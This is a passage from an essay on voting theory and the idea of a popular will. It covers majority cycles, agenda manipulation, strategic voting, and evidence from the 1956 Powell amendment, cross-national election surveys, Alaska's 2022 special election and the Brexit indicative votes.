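A small example shows what can happen without balance. The horizontal axis is the change in spending on sea walls since last year, in millions, and the vertical axis is the same for drainage. Voter A's ideal point is (0, 0), voter B's is (10, 0) and voter C's is (5, 9). The voters start at (5, 3), a reasonable compromise, and vote on three proposals in turn. The table gives each voter's distance from the policy, where smaller is better.

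| Policy | A's distance | B's distance | C's distance | Who prefers it to the policy above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 5.83 | 5.83 | 6.00 | (start) |
| (0, 5.7) | 5.70 | 11.51 | 5.99 | A and C |
| (10.4, 11.4) | 15.43 | 11.41 | 5.91 | B and C |
| (10.4, −11.3) | 15.36 | 11.31 | 21.01 | A and B |

Each proposal wins two votes to one. The final policy cuts drainage by 11.3 million, which nobody wanted, and all three voters like it much less than the compromise they started with. At every step the proposer offers two voters a tiny improvement, while the third bears a large loss, or an enormous one in the last step. C gains only 0.01 from the first change and loses 15 from the last.

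Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that this example is typical. If preferences depend only on distance, as they do here, and no policy is a Condorcet winner, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. Norman Schofield extended the result to a wider class of preferences in 1978, according to the encyclopedia article *McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem*. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) then showed that the shape of preferences hardly matters. As long as preferences are continuous and no two people's coincide locally, a majority path connects almost any two points. McKelvey adds in the abstract that someone can generally design an agenda of two-way votes that arrives at almost any policy, including policies that everybody considers worse than some alternative.

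These theorems establish which paths exist, but not whether a legislature will follow one. An agenda-setter who wanted to reach (10.4, −11.3) would need to know the voters' ideal points fairly precisely, keep rival proposals off the floor and stop at the right moment. The results are still troubling for anyone who treats the final vote as the people's instruction, because the last majority in the example is as real as the first.

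### The pull towards the centre

Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, use a circle called the yolk to measure how much freedom an agenda-setter has. A median line has at least half the voters' ideal points on it or to one side, and at least half on it or to the other side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. For three voters, it is the circle inside the triangle of their ideal points that touches all three sides, so in the example its centre is about (5, 2.9) and its radius is about 2.9.

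When preferences depend on distance, a majority never approves a policy that is more than two yolk radii further from the yolk's centre than the current policy. The limit here is about 5.9 per vote, and the three steps in the table moved the policy outwards by 5.7, 4.3 and 5.2. If C's ideal point were (5, 1) instead of (5, 9), the radius would be only 0.5. An agenda-setter starting from the centre would then need at least 14 votes to reach the same final policy, and people would probably notice long before the end. A path towards the centre is also much easier to design than one away from it, so Feld and colleagues expect plausible agendas to produce fairly central outcomes.

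Experiments support this to some extent. Morris Fiorina and Plott tested sixteen theories of committee behaviour in 1978, as the Linde Institute's *Detailed History of Experimental Economics at Caltech* recounts. The theory that consistently predicted well was that a committee chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one. When there was none, the results were still very regular, although the theory seemed to predict chaos. But McKelvey and Ordeshook report experiments with vote trading in which committees chose the Condorcet winner less than half the time, and conclude that its existence alone does not determine what a committee does.

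Grofman (1993), in *Public Choice, Civic Republicanism, and American Politics*, infers that the outcome will probably be reasonable even when no answer is clearly best. This is a good reply to the claim that majority rule can produce any outcome. It supports the transmission-belt ideal less well, because that ideal requires the statute to carry the people's will, not merely to fall within a reasonable range. A defender could retreat to the view that the popular will excludes extreme policies but does not choose among the rest. An official who enforced a central policy would then be faithful to the popular will in a weak sense, but someone other than the people would have chosen which central policy she enforces.

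### Voters who misreport and voters who look ahead

The examples so far assume that people vote sincerely at each stage, but voters can also manipulate a result by submitting false rankings. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers this way under any rule that always selects one winner without using chance, has at least three possible winners, and lets voters submit any rankings. The only exception is a rule that makes one voter a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

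In the earlier election with 55 voters, for example, D beats E under the Borda count by 136 points to 134. Twelve voters rank the candidates B, E, D, C, A. If one of them submits E, B, C, A, D instead, E gains a point and D loses two, so E wins by 135 to 134. By slightly misreporting her ranking, that voter gets her second choice instead of her third. Nobody could tell from the ballots that sincere voting would have elected D.

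The theorem proves that such opportunities exist, but they need not be common or easy to recognise. The voter in the example needs to know almost exactly how the other 54 will vote. Grofman also objects to calling this behaviour lying. Voting for a second choice to keep out a third is familiar, and most people would call it perfectly honest. I think he is right about the ethics, but a tactical vote is still poor evidence of what the voter wants most, so the problem for populism remains.

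Foresight can also protect voters against an agenda. In the five-member flying club, the members who favour small aircraft can see that large aircraft will win if the club decides on a uniform fleet. So they do better to vote for the mixed fleet in the first round, which then wins three votes to two. Theorists call this sophisticated voting. Riker's most famous example of tactical voting in Congress, the Powell amendment, depends on a claim that some members voted this way.

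By the same reasoning, the three voters avoid the expensive contractor. They know that D would beat B in the final vote, so in the second round they treat a vote for B as a vote for D. Voters 2 and 3 prefer C to D, so they keep C in. Everyone prefers A to D, so A would also survive if it beat C in the first round. The first vote therefore decides whether A or C is the final result, and C wins.

In 1980 Nicholas Miller described the options that remain possible when people vote like this. One option covers another if it beats the other by majority and beats everything that the other beats. A covers D, because A beats D and also beats B, the only option that D can beat. The uncovered set contains every option that no other option covers, which here means A, B and C. If voters are sophisticated and know each other's preferences, an agenda that puts options to the vote one after another, with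 the winner facing the next, always produces a member of this set. It can never produce an option that everyone ranks below some other available option, so it cannot produce the disastrous policy (10.4, −11.3), because everybody prefers (5, 3).

Sophisticated voting limits the chair's power but does not remove it. With Condorcet's three voters, a chair who wants C can no longer get it by introducing it last, but she can get it by starting with B against C and introducing A last. Voters can see that A would beat B and lose to C, so the first vote is in effect between A and C, and C wins. The uncovered set here contains all three options, and the chair can get any of them. Voters also need a great deal of information to protect themselves. The flying club's members largely lacked it, and did not know that anyone had designed the agenda for a purpose.

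If there is a Condorcet winner, sophisticated voters will choose it under any agenda of two-way majority votes, so nobody can change the result by manipulating the order of those votes. Anesi and Yu (2025) argue in *No Way Out* that a group with such a clear collective preference is more exposed to a different kind of manipulation. They imagine a committee that chooses a policy repeatedly and learns from the results. Suppose the committee is about to try its Condorcet winner, Y, but an interest group wants policy X. The interest group pays or persuades the committee to try X now.

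In general this can backfire, because a committee that tries X first learns different things and may turn to some third policy. But if there is always a Condorcet winner, Y still beats every other untried policy after the committee has tried X, so the committee's next choice must be X again or Y. If it is X, the group has gained a period. If it is Y, the group has lost nothing by intervening, because the committee has tried the same two policies it would otherwise have tried in the opposite order, and the future is the same.

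The argument assumes that the committee learns nothing about other policies from trying one. That is often false, since people can learn about sea walls in general from one that failed in a single town. The result does show that removing the agenda-setter's power would not by itself ensure that policy follows the committee's own preferences, but it doesn't show that interest groups can obtain influence cheaply.

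### Stability by rule

Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, report that when McKelvey's theorem appeared, some writers concluded that a science of politics was impossible. Yet legislatures do not constantly switch from one policy to another. Kenneth Shepsle attributed this to rules that limit what members can propose. Committees have separate jurisdictions, and amendments must concern the matter under discussion. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considers what happens when people vote on one dimension at a time. He and Barry Weingast later developed this into an account of what they called structure-induced equilibrium, a policy that is stable because the rules exclude the proposals that would defeat it.

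The three-voter budget becomes stable under such a rule. On sea walls, the voters want 0, 5 and 10, so the middle position is 5. On drainage, they want 0, 0 and 9, so the middle position is 0. If one committee may propose changes only to sea walls and another only to drainage, the voters settle on (5, 0), and no permitted proposal can defeat it. A and C, who form a majority, would both prefer (4, 1), but the rules prevent them from voting for it because it changes both budgets at once.

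Dividing the work differently produces a different stable policy. If one committee proposes the total budget and another proposes the difference between the two kinds of spending, the middle positions are a total of 10 and a difference of 0, so the voters settle on (5, 5). If instead one committee may only propose adding two million to sea walls for every million it adds to drainage, and the other may only propose taking a million from sea walls for every two million it adds to drainage, the voters settle on (7.6, 3.8). The table gives each voter's distance from each result.

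| How the rules divide the budget | Stable policy | A's distance | B's distance | C's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea walls; drainage | (5, 0) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 9.00 |
| Two-for-one packages; trade-offs | (7.6, 3.8) | 8.50 | 4.49 | 5.81 |
| Total; difference | (5, 5) | 7.07 | 7.07 | 4.00 |

If the voters could choose the rules and foresee the results, their majority preferences would cycle again, this time over rules instead of policies. A and B prefer separate budgets to the total-and-difference rule. A and C prefer the total-and-difference rule to packages. B and C prefer packages to separate budgets. Whoever sets the order of voting on the rules can therefore choose the policy.

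Riker made this general objection to Shepsle in 1980. People who lose under a rule have a reason to change it, so he expected institutions to inherit the instability of preferences over policy, though more slowly. The delay matters because members who adopt a rule for the next fifty years are not choosing (5, 0) or any other particular budget.

Requiring more than a bare majority also produces stability. If all three voters had to consent to a change, each would be a veto player, and so would an official who could refuse to carry it out. No proposal could then displace (5, 3), A's ideal point, or any other point in the triangle. Grofman is willing to accept some bias towards existing policy to avoid cycles. But it would be odd to call the surviving policy the will of the people when any other point in the triangle would have survived equally well if it had been the existing policy.

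So institutional stability gives officials a settled instruction to carry out, which is valuable, but it doesn't create a popular will where there was none. The content of the instruction depends partly on the rules. How much control this gives the people who made the rules depends on what they knew. Plott and Merlob, in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, studied designers who knew enough to steer a group towards the outcome they preferred by choosing the subcommittees, their chairs and their voting rules. The participants thought the procedure was fair.

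## Whether real majorities cycle: the Powell amendment and 253 national elections

An agenda-setter can exploit a majority cycle only where one exists. Riker's critics accept his mathematics but doubt that real majorities cycle often enough to matter. The best-known example he offers in response is the 1956 fight over school funding in the House of Representatives.

### School aid in 1956

The bill offered the states federal money to build schools. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1954 that segregated public schools were unconstitutional, and southern states were resisting the ruling. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat who represented Harlem, proposed an amendment denying the money to any state that did not comply. The House adopted his amendment on 5 July by 225 votes to 192, as Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122* records. It then defeated the amended bill by 224 to 194, according to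 Clinton and Meirowitz's *Integrating Voting Theory and Roll Call Analysis* (2003).

The House had three main options: the original bill, the amended bill and no bill. Taken at face value, the votes show that one majority preferred the amended bill to the original and another preferred no bill to the amended bill. If a majority also preferred the original bill to no bill, the House's preferences formed a cycle. Political scientists call such an amendment a killer amendment, because it defeats a bill that would have passed without it. *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* (Finocchiaro and Jenkins, 2006) points out that the conditions for a killer amendment together form a majority cycle.

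Riker sorted the members by how they voted on the two questions and inferred how each bloc ranked the possible outcomes. His totals are slightly larger than the official ones, apparently because he included absent members who had declared a position.

| Vote on the amendment | Vote on the amended bill | Members | Ranking Riker inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 132 | Amended, original, no bill |
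| No | Yes | 67 | Original, amended, no bill |
| No | No | 130 | Original, no bill, amended |
| Yes | No | 97 | No bill, amended, original |

The 130 who voted no twice were mostly southern Democrats. According to Riker, they wanted the money but not the condition. The 97 in the last row were nearly all Republicans who opposed federal aid. If every member had the ranking shown, the amended bill beat the original by 229 to 197 but lost to the option of passing no bill by 227 to 199, and the original would have beaten that option by 329 to 97.

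Only the second of these majorities is straightforward evidence of what members preferred, because the vote on the amended bill came last and nobody could gain by misreporting a preference in it. The vote on the amendment is harder to interpret. A Republican who wanted no school aid had a reason to vote for the amendment even if he disliked it, because it would turn southerners against the bill. Riker allowed for this possibility too. If the 97 really preferred no bill to the original bill, and the original bill to the amended one, then the original bill was a Condorcet winner and its opponents defeated it by voting strategically. With the other three rankings as in the table, there was a cycle only if at least 82 of the 97 voted sincerely on the amendment.

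### The vote the House did not take

The third majority is inferred, because the House never voted in 1956 on the original bill against no bill. The 199 members who voted for the amended bill were 15 short of a majority of the 426. If all 199 also preferred the original bill to no bill, Riker needed only 15 of the 130 members who voted no twice to share that preference. But some of Powell's supporters may have preferred no federal money to federal money for segregated schools, and each of them would have raised the number Riker needed by one.

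Most of the criticism concerns the southerners. Finocchiaro and Jenkins cite several studies, including Krehbiel and Rivers (1990), that question whether most southern Democrats had ever supported the bill. If they opposed federal aid with or without the amendment, then passing no bill was probably the Condorcet winner, and the House reached the result most of its members wanted. Mackie's *Assuming irrational actors* (2003) builds on Krehbiel and Rivers's account.

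A later vote supports the critics. In 1957 the House killed a school-aid bill that did not contain Powell's amendment, by 208 to 203. This is close to the comparison missing from 1956, but it does not establish what the House would have done that year, because there had been an election in between and the result would have gone the other way if three members had switched sides.

Because strategic voting can defeat a killer amendment, Riker had to explain why members who wanted both school aid and desegregation did not vote against the Powell amendment to save the bill. In the second version of his account, which dropped the claim of a natural cycle and revised the estimates of members' preferences, he answered that their constituents would not have tolerated such a vote. But Mackie reports that the same members voted strategically against a desegregation amendment in 1957, and he thinks this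 destroys the second version. It certainly damages that version, though Riker could perhaps reply that the defeat of 1956 gave these members a recent example they could use to explain the vote at home.

Clinton and Meirowitz tested statistically whether members expected the amendment to kill the bill. Their model uses 452 votes across three Congresses to estimate the positions of members and bills on a two-dimensional map, where the dimensions are roughly left–right ideology and civil rights. If members expected the bill to fail once amended, they should have treated a vote for the amendment as a vote for no bill, and the two outcomes should occupy the same point on the map. The two points were well apart for northern and southern Democrats. They were closest for Republicans, but even then the estimates hardly overlapped. A model that required the two points to be the same fitted the votes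 much worse.

This counts against the story of strategic Republicans but not against the cycle, because a cycle depends on what members preferred, not on what they foresaw. Riker's first version requires that the 97 voted sincerely for the amendment. The test also assumes that members kept the same preferences through all three Congresses and that the school bills of 1956, 1957 and 1960 were interchangeable in important respects. By 1960 the politics had changed enough for the House to adopt a Powell amendment by 218 to 181 (Voteview, *86th Congress > House > Vote 136*) and then pass the bill by 206 to 189.

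The best evidence for the missing majority came from party archives. Party leaders in Congress employ whips, who ask members in advance how they will vote. Evans's *Whip Counts* assembles a nearly complete record of these counts for House Democrats from 1955 to 1986. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that Evans and colleagues found a count, taken in expectation of a simple vote on the school bill, that listed enough southern Democrats as supporters or likely supporters for the bill to have passed easily. A promise to a whip is not a vote, but this count is better evidence than the 1957 vote because the whips asked the right members nearly the right question at the right time.

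So it seems more likely than not that a majority of the House would have accepted the original bill in 1956. If so, whether the House had a cycle or a Condorcet winner that lost depends on how many of the 97 were sincere, which is still uncertain. The three-option account also leaves out a motion to substitute the administration's own programme, which the House rejected by 262 to 158, according to Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 123*. At least 68 of the members who rejected the substitute also did not vote for the amended bill, and some of them may have wanted to keep a bill that would be easy to defeat.

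The dispute casts some doubt on Riker's claim that nobody can know what voters really prefer. Mackie, in *All Men Are Liars*, argues that one vote may conceal a preference, but a series of votes on similar questions and the debate around them give enough evidence for a fallible but usable judgement. Everyone who has argued about the Powell amendment, including Riker, has relied on this kind of evidence. It has ruled out some accounts and made others more probable, as one would expect if preferences are hard to discover but not unknowable.

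Even if Riker is right about 1956, the case may be unusual. Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched the House's votes from 1953 to 2004 for bills that it amended and then defeated, and found only five amendments that looked like true killers. But their search could only detect cycles that led to a bill's defeat, so it would have missed any in which the leadership kept a killer amendment off the floor or members saw through it and voted it down.

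### A search across 59 countries

Elections are easier to study systematically, because researchers can ask voters about every party. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys taken after 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. Respondents rated how much they liked each of up to nine parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned these ratings into rankings, treating equal scores as indifference, and compared every pair by majority vote.

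They found a Condorcet winner in all 212 parliamentary elections and in 40 of the 41 presidential elections. The exception was Peru in 2011. To check whether the result depended on who happened to answer the surveys, they drew 10,000 new samples from each survey. Each sample was as large as the original, but some respondents appeared more than once and others not at all. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of the 10,000 samples produced a cycle.

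The Peruvian cycle is fragile, appearing in only about a quarter of the new samples. When Barbaro and Kurella weighted the answers to correct for groups of voters that the survey had under-represented, the cycle disappeared from all of them, and the former president Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7%. In the Croatian election of 2007, however, weighting produced cycles in 11.4% of the samples. Weights exist for only some of the elections, so weighting the others might change a few more results, though hardly enough to alter the general picture.

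Cycles can also occur among parties that all lose to the Condorcet winner. Barbaro and Kurella checked roughly 8,000 sets of three parties or candidates and found five cycles.

These results favour the populist much more than the older evidence does. In a survey of earlier research, *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (2014), Adrian Van Deemen counted 25 cycles in 265 elections, or about 9%. This is roughly the rate expected in a large electorate with three options if every ranking were equally likely, which is odd for real voters. Barbaro and Kurella report that research on real elections had mostly concerned small or special electorates, such as universities and professional associations, and had seldom tested whether a cycle could be due to sampling error. They accept only two probable cycles from the earlier literature on national elections, in Denmark in 1994 and the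 United States in 2016.

With ranked ballots, voters supply the rankings themselves, so researchers don't have to convert ratings. In *An Examination of Ranked-Choice Voting in the United States, 2004–2022* (2023), Adam Graham-Squire and David McCune studied 182 American elections and concluded that the paradoxes known to theorists seldom appear in practice. But the ballots from a 2021 Minneapolis city council race contain a majority cycle among the three leading candidates.

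Zuheir Desai and Tasos Kalandrakis reached a more qualified conclusion in 2025. According to Barbaro and Kurella's summary, they studied 196 parliamentary elections and found that most had no strict Condorcet winner, but every one had at least one party that no majority wanted to replace with another. The Dutch election of 2017 shows how much can depend on this distinction. Of the 938 people in Barbaro and Kurella's sample, 342 preferred the centrist party D66 to the conservative VVD, 327 preferred the VVD, and the rest expressed no preference between them. D66 wins if only people with a preference are counted, but neither party had the support of more than half the sample.

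A party that no majority wants to replace is good enough for someone who only fears chaos, but not for someone who wants officials to carry out the people's will. The lack of a majority for replacing a party gives it a much weaker mandate than a majority that prefers it.

### Why cycles are rare

The main explanation is that voters' preferences have a similar structure even when the voters disagree. They tend to be roughly single-peaked, which means that each voter has a favourite position on a line, such as left to right, and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction.

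Suppose there are three parties, Left, Middle and Right, and an odd number of voters who are never indifferent. If preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks Middle last, so any voter who prefers Left to Middle also prefers Middle to Right. If a majority prefers Left to Middle, the same majority therefore prefers Left to Right, and Left beats both other parties. Likewise, if a majority prefers Right to Middle, Right beats both others. If neither majority exists, Middle beats both. So there is always a Condorcet winner. The argument extends to more than three parties because any majority cycle without ties contains a cycle of three.

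The school bill fits this explanation. If members had disagreed only about the amount of federal aid, they could have lined up from those who wanted the least to those who wanted the most. Powell's amendment made them vote on race as well, and the southerners who wanted the money but not the condition no longer fitted on that line. Finocchiaro and Jenkins argue that a classic killer amendment always needs a second dimension like this. According to Mackie, Riker accepted that cycles are rare when nobody contrives them. He worried that politicians could contrive them, and one method he described was to introduce a new issue.

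No large electorate is perfectly single-peaked, since some people always rank the middle party last. But the proof suggests why a rough resemblance is enough. In the Dutch example, about 80% of the sample had single-peaked preferences over D66, the VVD and a third party, GroenLinks. GroenLinks lost to the VVD by 368 to 376, and both this result and D66's lead over the VVD look close enough to reverse by chance. GroenLinks would then beat the VVD, and the VVD would beat D66. Sixteen additional respondents could reverse both majorities, but only if all sixteen ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last. Only 50 of the 938 respondents had that ranking, because few people who like the party on the left best like the party in the centre least. Additional respondents with other rankings would mostly cancel out or push the result the other way.

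Barbaro and Kurella found a similar pattern elsewhere. Respondents tended to give lower ratings to parties further from them on the left–right scale. Barbaro and Kurella also tested whether each party's or candidate's positions in the rankings could have come from people ranking at random, and rejected this for 1,422 of 1,429 parties and candidates. But they needed three dimensions to describe the ratings adequately in 49% of the elections, and two in another 34%.

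Discussion may bring preferences closer to single-peakedness. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them question experts and discuss the issue in small groups, and then survey them again. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List and colleagues compared participants' rankings before and after these polls. They measured a group's closeness to single-peakedness as the largest share of its members whose preferences were single-peaked on the same ordering of the options.

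That share generally rose, and it rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated effectively. Participants seem to have come to share a view of what they disagreed about, though they did not generally agree more about which option was best. Sharing that view is enough to make a cycle less likely.

The finding helps defenders of the popular will, who can say that the people form one by talking. But participants in a deliberative poll do not write their own briefing materials. If the organisers present energy policy as a choice between cheap and clean power, participants may well come to rank the options on that dimension, and a different briefing might have produced a different dimension and a different winner. A government that commissioned its own briefing might favour a particular winner, though the researchers do not.

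### Parties and policies

Voters choose among a handful of parties, but officials have to apply policies that could differ in thousands of ways, so the absence of cycles among parties is rather weak evidence about cycles among policies.

The three voters who disagreed about spending on sea walls and drainage show why. Suppose three parties each propose a different voter's ideal budget, and a fourth proposes the compromise the voters started from. The compromise beats each ideal budget by two votes to one, because only the voter whose ideal it is votes against the compromise. A survey about the four parties would show a Condorcet winner and no threat of instability. Yet once anyone could propose any budget, a majority abandoned the compromise at the first vote.

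Barbaro and Kurella's results are consistent with this. Most of their elections had two or three dimensions of disagreement, and with that many, the conditions for a Condorcet winner among all possible policies almost never hold. But parties occupy only a few points in the policy space, and they don't choose them at random; they take positions they hope will attract votes.

The data suggest that an electorate often has a majority preference about who should govern, but that is the question on which administrators least need a popular will. The data don't help an official decide how much extra risk to accept for a slightly more effective drug. Election surveys don't cover such questions, and no one has shown that majority preferences on them would be consistent. They wouldn't necessarily cycle either, because many regulatory questions have one obvious dimension, such as the permitted amount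 of a pollutant, and preferences about it may well be single-peaked. Cycles are more likely when the choice is between packages that trade one thing against another, as most statutes do.

### Condorcet winners who lose

Even when a Condorcet winner exists, the voting method may elect someone else. In August 2022 Alaska held a special election for its seat in the House of Representatives, using ranked ballots and an instant runoff. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, had about 40% of first preferences, and the Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich had about 31% and 28%. Begich was eliminated first, and Peltola then beat Palin by roughly 51.5% to 48.5%. But the ballots show that Begich would have beaten either rival head to head, Peltola by about five percentage points and Palin by much more. He lost because too few voters ranked him first, though many ranked him second.

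Alaska published the ballots, so their contents are not in doubt. Majority preferences did not form a cycle, and nothing was hidden in the agenda. If a popular will is whatever a majority prefers to each alternative, Alaskans had one, but a different candidate won the seat under the election law.

This also happens under voting systems other than the instant runoff. In Barbaro and Kurella's data, the Condorcet winner was the largest party in only 61% of parliamentary elections under proportional representation, and it provided the prime minister in 66%. For presidential elections, the figures were 79% and 78%. D66 was the Condorcet winner in the Netherlands in 2010 with about 7% of the vote, because many voters found it acceptable even though it was the favourite of few. The most extreme case was the Mexican presidential election of 2000, which Vicente Fox won although he would have lost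 to each of his main rivals one-on-one. The Condorcet winner came third.

Coalitions soften this somewhat. Under proportional representation, the Condorcet winner entered the government 89% of the time, at least as a junior partner. But a junior partner does not write the whole programme, so a civil servant who obeys such a government carries out a bargain between several parties, only one of which is the party that majorities preferred to all the others.

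The same data do weaken another of Riker's arguments, that results are arbitrary because reasonable voting rules disagree. When Barbaro and Kurella applied the Borda count to their rankings, 93.4% of its winners were also Condorcet winners. The two rules that theorists most often contrast therefore usually agree, and both differ more from the rules that countries use than from each other.

### Whether rarity rescues the principle

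Ingham's imaginary election counts against the principle that an outcome is illegitimate if the people prefer another, even if real majorities never cycle. A defender's natural response is to limit the principle to ordinary conditions, which do not include an electorate split into three equal groups whose rankings form a cycle.

Ingham replies that the limit is ad hoc unless there is some reason for it besides improbability. Members of a cyclical electorate disagree a great deal, perhaps even about whether left and right are the relevant terms. Disagreement is the usual reason for having democracy, so it would be strange if a principle of democratic legitimacy stopped applying when there was too much of it. He adds that a large electorate already contains people with every possible ranking of a few candidates, so a cyclical electorate differs from an ordinary one only in how many people hold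 each ranking. Public debate could change those numbers. The deliberative polls suggest that debate tends to make cycles less likely, but Ingham's argument requires only that it could produce one.

Nor can a defender escape by demanding more than a bare majority. Suppose the people count as preferring one option to another only when three-quarters of them do, and an electorate divides equally among these four rankings:

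| Quarter of the voters | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C | D |
| Second | B | C | D | A |
| Third | C | D | A | B |
| Fourth | D | A | B | C |

Three-quarters of the voters prefer A to B, and equally large shares prefer B to C, C to D, and D to A. For every option, there is then another that the people prefer, even on the stricter definition. Ingham cites a general result that if the required share is q of n voters, such cycles can occur whenever there are at least 1/(1 − q/n) options. With a 90% threshold, a cycle requires at least ten options. Only a requirement of unanimity rules out cycles altogether, and unanimous preferences are too rare to guide a government.

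This is convincing as an argument about what legitimacy means, but it is a weaker objection to a working rule for officials. Such a rule might be sound in nearly all the situations officials will meet, just as a building code can be good even if it would fail in an earthquake stronger than any the region has known. Ingham grants that the frequency of cycles matters for other uses of Arrow's theorem, such as predicting whether majority rule will be unstable. The defender could also make the limit less arbitrary by adding that where there is no popular will, officials should carry out the result of a fair procedure.

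That position is coherent, but the Alaska election is a hard case for it. The election took place under ordinary conditions, and a majority preferred another candidate, Begich, to the winner, Peltola. On the defender's rule, Peltola had no legitimate claim to the seat, yet hardly anybody would say that Congress should have refused to admit her. A determined populist may answer that the voting rule was at fault and Begich should have won. Otherwise, the defender has to admit that a fair procedure can make a result binding even when it goes against an existing popular will. It is then hard to see what the popular will adds to the official's reason to obey.

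## Brexit: a majority for leaving and none for any way of leaving

Alaska could elect a candidate even though a majority preferred another because three candidates were on the ballot. This cannot happen in a referendum with two options if people vote sincerely. On 23 June 2016 the United Kingdom held a referendum on whether to remain in the European Union or leave it, and Leave won by 51.9% to 48.1%. As an instruction to government this was simple, but there were several ways to leave, and by April 2019 the House of Commons had rejected every one it had voted on.

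The main options differed in how closely Britain would stay tied to the EU's economy.

- Close alignment: Norway is outside the EU but takes part in its single market, and follows most of the market's rules without a vote on them. A British plan called Common Market 2.0 would have added a customs arrangement.
- A customs union: Britain and the EU would charge no tariffs on each other's goods and the same tariffs on everyone else's, so Britain could not set its own.
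- The negotiated agreement: Theresa May, the prime minister, reached this with the EU in November 2018. It set the terms of departure but left much of the future relationship to later talks.
- No agreement: Britain's membership would simply end at the deadline.

May narrowed the choice long before the Commons voted. In a January 2017 speech she ruled out both the single market and a common customs union, which Hertie School's *Brexit as hard as it gets* called a sign of "the hardest of hard Brexits". The referendum question did not require her to rule out either. According to UCL Europe Blog's *How empowering party members produced a Brexit the voters didn't want* (2021), proper discussion of the legal form of Brexit began only after the referendum.

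### Fifteen votes and no majority

The Commons rejected May's agreement by 432 votes to 202 on 15 January 2019, by 391 to 242 on 12 March and by 344 to 286 on 29 March. On 13 March it also voted by 321 to 278 against leaving without an agreement. UK Parliament's *House of Commons vote on no-deal Brexit* (2019) explains that this vote had no legal force. Leaving without an agreement remained the legal default.

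A cross-party group led by the Conservative Oliver Letwin then took control of the Commons timetable to hold indicative votes, non-binding votes to find out which options have support. MPs proposed sixteen motions for 27 March, and the Speaker selected eight. MPs could vote for as many as they liked. The House voted on four more motions on 1 April. The table gives the totals for the leading options and a few others, from *Twelve Votes for an Exit* (Giuliani, 2021).

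| Option | 27 March, for–against | 1 April, for–against |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum to confirm any agreement | 268–295 | 280–292 |
| Customs union | 264–272 | 273–276 |
| Labour's alternative plan | 237–307 | no vote |
| Common Market 2.0 | 188–283 | 261–282 |
| Cancelling Brexit if the alternative is no agreement | 184–293 | 191–292 (revised motion) |
| No agreement | 160–400 | no vote |

Sayer (2019) notes in *What They Don't Want* that politicians and pundits immediately identified different winners. The confirmatory referendum had the most votes in favour, while the customs union had the fewest against and lost by the narrowest margin. The two options were compatible, since Britain could have held a referendum on an agreement that included a customs union.

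### Why the defeats do not prove a cycle

The series of yes-or-no votes in the Commons could have failed whether members' preferences formed a majority cycle or produced a clear Condorcet winner. Two hypothetical parliaments of 100 members, each choosing between no deal, the agreement and remaining, can illustrate both cases.

| Members | Ranking in parliament 1 | Ranking in parliament 2 |
|---|---|---|
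| 40 | No deal, agreement, remain | No deal, remain, agreement |
| 25 | Agreement, no deal, remain | Agreement, no deal, remain |
| 35 | Remain, agreement, no deal | Remain, agreement, no deal |

If members vote yes only to their first choice, both parliaments reject no deal by 60 to 40, the agreement by 75 to 25 and remaining by 65 to 35. The agreement has the least support in these yes-or-no votes, but in parliament 1 it is the Condorcet winner, beating no deal by 60 to 40 and remaining by 65 to 35. Parliament 2 has no Condorcet winner, because the agreement beats no deal, no deal beats remaining, and remaining beats the agreement by 75 to 25.

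A vote against a single option is weak evidence of which alternative an MP prefers. VoxEU's *Parliamentary Brexit endgame* points out that MPs were comparing each proposal with further talks and an uncertain future. The MPs who opposed Common Market 2.0 on 1 April can't all have thought it was too close to the EU. They included 228 Conservatives and all ten members of the pro-Brexit Democratic Unionist Party, but also the one Green MP and all eleven members of the Independent Group, who wanted another referendum, according to BrexitCentral's *Results of the Brexit indicative votes II*.

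Some MPs were also voting tactically. Giuliani finds that the procedure encouraged supporters of a soft exit to vote against options they could tolerate to make their favourite look stronger. Kenneth Clarke, who proposed the customs union, complained that supporters of a second referendum and of Common Market 2.0 had voted it down although they "had nothing against" it. He had asked for a ranked ballot beforehand. Aidt, Chadha and Sabourian proposed instead that the House eliminate the least popular option in each round until two remained. Either method would have forced a result, which the indicative votes could not do. A researcher told PoliticsHome's *Indicative votes the way to break the Brexit logjam* that several options might have passed, leaving ministers with no way to tell which the House liked best.

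### Reconstructing the rankings

In the VoxEU article, Tyson tries to infer MPs' missing rankings from six of the votes, two each for remaining, the agreement and no deal. He treats an MP who backed the agreement in January as a stronger supporter than one who held out until the third vote. Where the votes leave a ranking open, he works out what follows from different assumptions.

The agreement beats no deal by an enormous margin on every assumption. It also beats remaining if at least 41 MPs in certain groups, mostly Labour loyalists, secretly ranked the agreement first. If fewer did, there is either a majority for remaining over both alternatives or a cycle. A cycle requires that more Labour loyalists preferred no deal to remaining than Conservative loyalists preferred remaining to no deal. Tyson calls a cycle "a distinct possibility", but this condition seems hard to meet because Labour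 was mostly trying to soften or stop Brexit.

Sayer instead places the options on a line from hard Brexit to remaining, gives each MP a position based on their votes, and assumes that MPs prefer options closer to their own position. Common Market 2.0 is then the Condorcet winner, beating the customs union by 323 to 314. When he adjusts the spacing and order of the options to fit the votes better, the customs union wins. These results are useful evidence that a softer policy could have succeeded, but they aren't evidence against a cycle, because preferences based on distance along a single line never produce one.

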